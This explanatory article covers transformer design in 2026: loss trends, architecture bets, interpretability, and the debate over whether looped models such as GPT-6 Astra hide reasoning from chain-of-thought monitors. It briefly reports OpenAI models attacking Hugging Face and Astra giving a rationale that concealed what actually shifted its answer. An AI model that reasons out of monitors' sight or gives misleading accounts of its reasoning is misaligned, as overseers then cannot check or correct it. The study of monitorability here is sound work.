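*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analyses these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

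A new architecture, better data or more compute could cause a break like this, and the loss figures alone don't show which did. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes most of the change to two years of accumulated research arriving at once, followed by a quick increase in compute after OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining. That explanation doesn't single out architecture, and it would make the speed-up partly a recovery from an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

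For the same reason, loss is only a partial guide to ability. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability show no comparable break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long output.

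### The Frankle and Rush bet

Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the "state-of-the-art position" for "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing". Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition.

Rush explained the bet in an episode of the CS224U podcast (2022). While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, Rush concluded that nothing important had changed in the core structure. The improvements had come from datasets, pretraining and extensions, and code from 2017 would still look familiar. But S4, a design closer in spirit to a recurrent network, was doing well on some tasks, and Rush hoped that a small laboratory could still invent something radically different.

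Even so, Rush expected to lose. A very large model takes years of planning, which discourages risky design changes. Chip makers may also build hardware around the transformer, which would make alternatives even harder to explore. These reasons concern the economics of research, so a better design could exist even if he lost.

Forecasts have mostly favoured Frankle, but with very different degrees of confidence. The Metaculus question that will_aldred and elifland posted in May 2024 stood at 72% for the transformer on 20 October 2024, 90% on 22 February 2025 and 98% on 22 November 2025, though only 19 people had forecast by then. On Manifold, which uses play money, the probability was 56% on 17 August 2025 and 64% on 19 April 2026. One trader there stopped betting against the transformer because they expected most researchers to give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement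 learning instead.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "Transformer-like" covers. One trader asked Rush and reported that a mixture of experts counts as long as the experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combine attention with other kinds of layer, and it is unclear from the proposition whether these count.

### Hybrids and cheaper attention

Hybrids exist because full attention takes a lot of computation and memory on long texts. In a decoder-only transformer, each head scores about 5 billion pairs of tokens for a text of 100,000 tokens. While generating, the model also stores the key and value of every earlier token. With vectors of 64 numbers, as in the 2017 design, that comes to 12.8 million numbers per head.

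Sliding-window attention compares each token only with the most recent ones. A window of 1,000 tokens cuts the 5 billion pairs to about 100 million, but information from further back has to travel through several layers. Sparse attention selects a limited set of earlier tokens, which need not be recent. Other methods keep all the tokens but save memory by sharing keys and values between heads or compressing them.

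Linear attention replaces the softmax with a function applied to each query and key separately, so the multiplications can run in a different order. The layer adds the product of each token's key and value to a running table and multiplies the current query by that table. With vectors of 64 numbers, the table has 4,096 entries however long the text is. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the table can't preserve every detail. It is a running summary, much like the hidden state that the transformer's designers had discarded, but training can still process many tokens in parallel.

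A hybrid uses layers that need less computation than full attention for most of the network, and keeps some full attention layers for exact recall of distant text. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, contrasts the varied attention in current models with Meta's Llama of 2022 and 2023, a plain stack of repeated transformer modules. If a hybrid led the benchmarks on 1 January 2027, Frankle could point to its attention layers and Rush to the recurrent-style layers around them. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is meant to avoid this dispute by listing the required components, including multi-head self-attention, and the modifications it allows. The market stood at 63% on 29 October 2025, with ten traders, and its creator alone decides the outcome.

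### What the transformer's inventors did next

Some of the transformer's inventors are looking beyond it. Llion Jones, who wrote the project's initial code and is now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, is "sick" of transformers, according to a VentureBeat headline.

Noam Shazeer, who proposed scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) cites a post by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as its source for the new role. Less than two years earlier, Google had spent about $2.7 billion on a deal that brought Shazeer back from the chatbot company Character.AI and licensed its technology. Huxiu presents the move as part of a search for a successor to the transformer, arguing that transformers are poor at maintaining an internal state that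 changes over time. The job title is equally consistent with further modifications to attention.

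## What the design means for inspecting AI reasoning (2021 to 2026)

"Attention Is All You Need" suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. Its appendix has pictures of individual heads' attention weights on example sentences. Different heads had clearly learned different tasks, and many seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence.

Attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not what that information is or how later layers use it. A head can give most of its weight to the word "river" and still pass on little that affects the output.

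### A shared running sum

In "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic aimed to reverse engineer a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes this comparison.

Their central idea comes from the residual connections, which make a token's vector after L layers a sum:

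x_final = x_0 + a_1 + f_1 + a_2 + f_2 + … + a_L + f_L

Here x_0 is the embedding, and a_1 and f_1 are the outputs of the attention and the feed-forward network in layer 1. Elhage and colleagues called this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. Information that an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it out.

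This helps researchers because the network computes its score for each possible next token from the same sum. If "river" gets a score of 6, they can work out that, say, 4 came from one head in layer 3 and 2 from everything else. The split is less clean in the 2017 design than in most later transformers, because its normalisation rescales the sum after every step.

Elhage and colleagues traced a mechanism that small transformers with only attention layers use to continue repeated text. For example, a text might contain "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. A head in the first layer adds to the vector for "Curie" the information that the previous token was "Marie". At the second "Marie", a head in the next layer uses this information to attend to "Curie" and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. The mechanism needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

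### Individual neurons

The feed-forward networks were harder to understand. Each neuron is one entry of the expanded vector inside a network, and it adds one fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the running sum. A neuron would be a convenient unit to study if it had a single meaning.

Anthropic (2023) concluded that a single neuron usually doesn't represent a single concept, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the standard example, one neuron in Inception v1, an image model that is not a transformer, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with fewer neurons than concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead.

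In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of Inception v1. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

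Anthropic's evidence for language models came a month later. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model, for example, activates in two passages that look unrelated, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both.

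A model can be hard to follow even when its individual neurons are clear. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tests how many neurons matter for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in one model raised its loss by 2.9%, and extends the test to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the increase in loss equally small fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twenty-fold.

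According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Even a label for every neuron would not explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Still, the labels already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

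### Why long reasoning goes into text

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is much easier to inspect than neurons. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, gives the example of a model finding two numbers that add to 10 and multiply to 21. The model first tries 5 and 5, calculates that their product is 25, then tries 3 and 7.

The transformer's structure gives a reason to expect long reasoning to appear in the text a model writes. To produce each token, the model passes information up through a fixed number of layers. Attention lets a layer use information from earlier tokens, but only what the layer below has computed. If a result first appears in layer 30 at one token, later tokens can use it only from layer 31 upward. A longer prompt therefore allows more work in parallel but no more steps in sequence. The model can send a result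 from the top layer back to the bottom only by writing a token, which becomes part of its input.

For example, a model might be able to do 10 dependent steps per token, while a calculation requires 40 steps, each using the previous step's result. In this example, every result fits into one token.

| Token written | Steps done inside the network | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | Result of step 10 |
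| 2 | 11 to 20 | Result of step 20 |
| 3 | 21 to 30 | Result of step 30 |
| 4 | 31 to 40 | The answer |

If the model had to answer at once, it could only guess after step 10. The chain of thought lets a reader check the calculation at three points before the answer, but the steps between those points remain hidden.

The limit applies only to steps that must happen in order. Adding 40 numbers one at a time takes 39 steps, but a network could add them in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and finish in six rounds. The number of steps a person would take is therefore a poor guide to what a model has to write down. Real models also do far more than 10 steps per token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post, cites an estimate of about 400 sequential operations for GPT-3.

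"Chain of Thought Monitorability", a joint paper published in July 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, described this visibility as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety and warned that changes in training or architecture could remove it. The visibility proved useful a year later, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, that investigators had few other ways to work out what had happened.

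The fixed-depth argument doesn't rule out short hidden reasoning, and models can now do more with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with its written reasoning switched off, Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that Astra seems to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head".

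The argument also does not show that the text matches the computation. In one of OpenAI's tests, adding a patient's opinion to health questions shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer, an idea dating from 2018, runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from July 2026, passes each token through its 22 layers twice. As Raschka explains, this takes about as much computation as a model with 44 different layers but needs half as many layer parameters.

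In February 2025, Geiping and colleagues applied repeated layers to reasoning in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model. Huginn has two initial layers, four shared layers that it repeats, and two final layers, so 32 loops give it a depth of 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of loops during training, which lets users choose the number when they run the model. Scores on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while scores in mathematics and programming improved with more.

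Their paper calls this latent reasoning, because the extra work happens in vectors instead of text. If the model in the 40-step example learned to use its layers four times per token, it could finish the calculation before writing anything. Huginn can still write a chain of thought. Unlike the recurrent networks that the transformer replaced, it loops over layers within one token and doesn't carry a separate hidden state from each token to the next.

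Estimates of how much computation looping saves vary widely. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a September 2026 comparison that held computation per token, parameters and memory for keys and values roughly equal, and found a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training compute. The smaller range is a better guide to the effect of looping itself because the comparison controlled for those other factors.

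### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses looping and that this obscures some or all of its reasoning. According to Kahn, only part of the architecture is looped.

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, was "extremely concerned", according to *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Slashdot's repost of a TechCrunch report. He didn't know whether Astra itself was much harder to monitor, but feared that OpenAI could later "massively increase the recurrence". Greenblatt's biggest concern was that models would come to reason "entirely or almost entirely in latent space".

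Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring is "a core goal of our current research program". He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the 40-step example, doubling the depth would allow 20 steps per token, so one visible result instead of three would appear before the answer.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reported that OpenAI disputes The Information's account, without specifying which part. It also reported that OpenAI denies that Astra's reasoning has moved into a hidden layer. The company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional. Pachocki's statement neither confirms nor denies looping, and Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers spoke of limiting its use to keep the reasoning legible. The disagreement therefore seems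 to be about how looping affected readability, not whether Astra uses it. Raschka also thinks it highly likely that Astra does, though OpenAI has not officially confirmed it.

OpenAI's system card reports a "substantial decrease" from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in how much the chain of thought reveals to a monitor. Most of the decrease came from shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the difference between the models mostly disappeared for longer chains, but it remained in two of the tests.

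Astra is also better than Sol at following instructions about the form of its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. It succeeded in 60.9% of chains of about 1,000 tokens, against 16.1% for Sol. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for this difference, but it doesn't say the same about the shorter chains. Pachocki said more broadly that monitoring is getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and promised to explain later. Without that explanation, looping remains a possible contributor.

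Raschka argues that looping adds hidden computation much as extra layers would, and that larger models have long needed fewer written tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger Sol for similar results, but Raschka doubts that anyone is very concerned that Sol is much less interpretable. A capable model may need fewer tokens because it makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing.

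This is convincing for models of equal depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* likewise finds no reason why 32 layers run twice should be harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. However, a developer has to train an ordinary model at its full depth, but might be able to add loops to a recurrent model after training. Greenblatt called this a "dial" and asked whether OpenAI could easily turn it up. Huginn shows that adding loops can work in a small model. It was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64.

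Larger models have used fewer loops so far, according to a summary of the research in the same post. The AI model Claude Fable wrote the summary, and the post's author had not read most of the papers. The largest looped model it lists has 20 billion parameters and uses two loops, and it mentions no direct test of whether more loops would help at the scale of the leading models. Whether they would help matters more to Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's fears than Astra's present depth does.

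Doubling the depth could still be significant. Earlier experiments by the post's author and colleagues suggested that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without written reasoning. At that rate, twice the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

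### Looping after Astra

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project warned Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Two more companies announced looped models in November. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.4* that Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token, and that the company says this helps the model reach the right answer in fewer tokens. Hidden computation therefore replaces some of the written reasoning, which is a small example of the trade-off that worries Shlegeris and Greenblatt.

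Three days later, on 23 November, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.4. Faisal (2026) reports in *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision* that it runs 28 layers of the earlier GLM-5 base model twice. Zhipu claims that the model, which has 750 billion parameters, performs like one with 2 to 3 trillion, but Maier (2026) points out in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that the company published no benchmark scores for it. Nanbeige had looped its layers before the reports about Astra, so neither release is evidence that OpenAI set a precedent.

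*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work and towards tools that monitor their internal activity directly. Research on neurons could contribute to such tools, but testingthewaters cautions that nobody outside the AI labs knows whether the published methods work on models whose architecture is secret.
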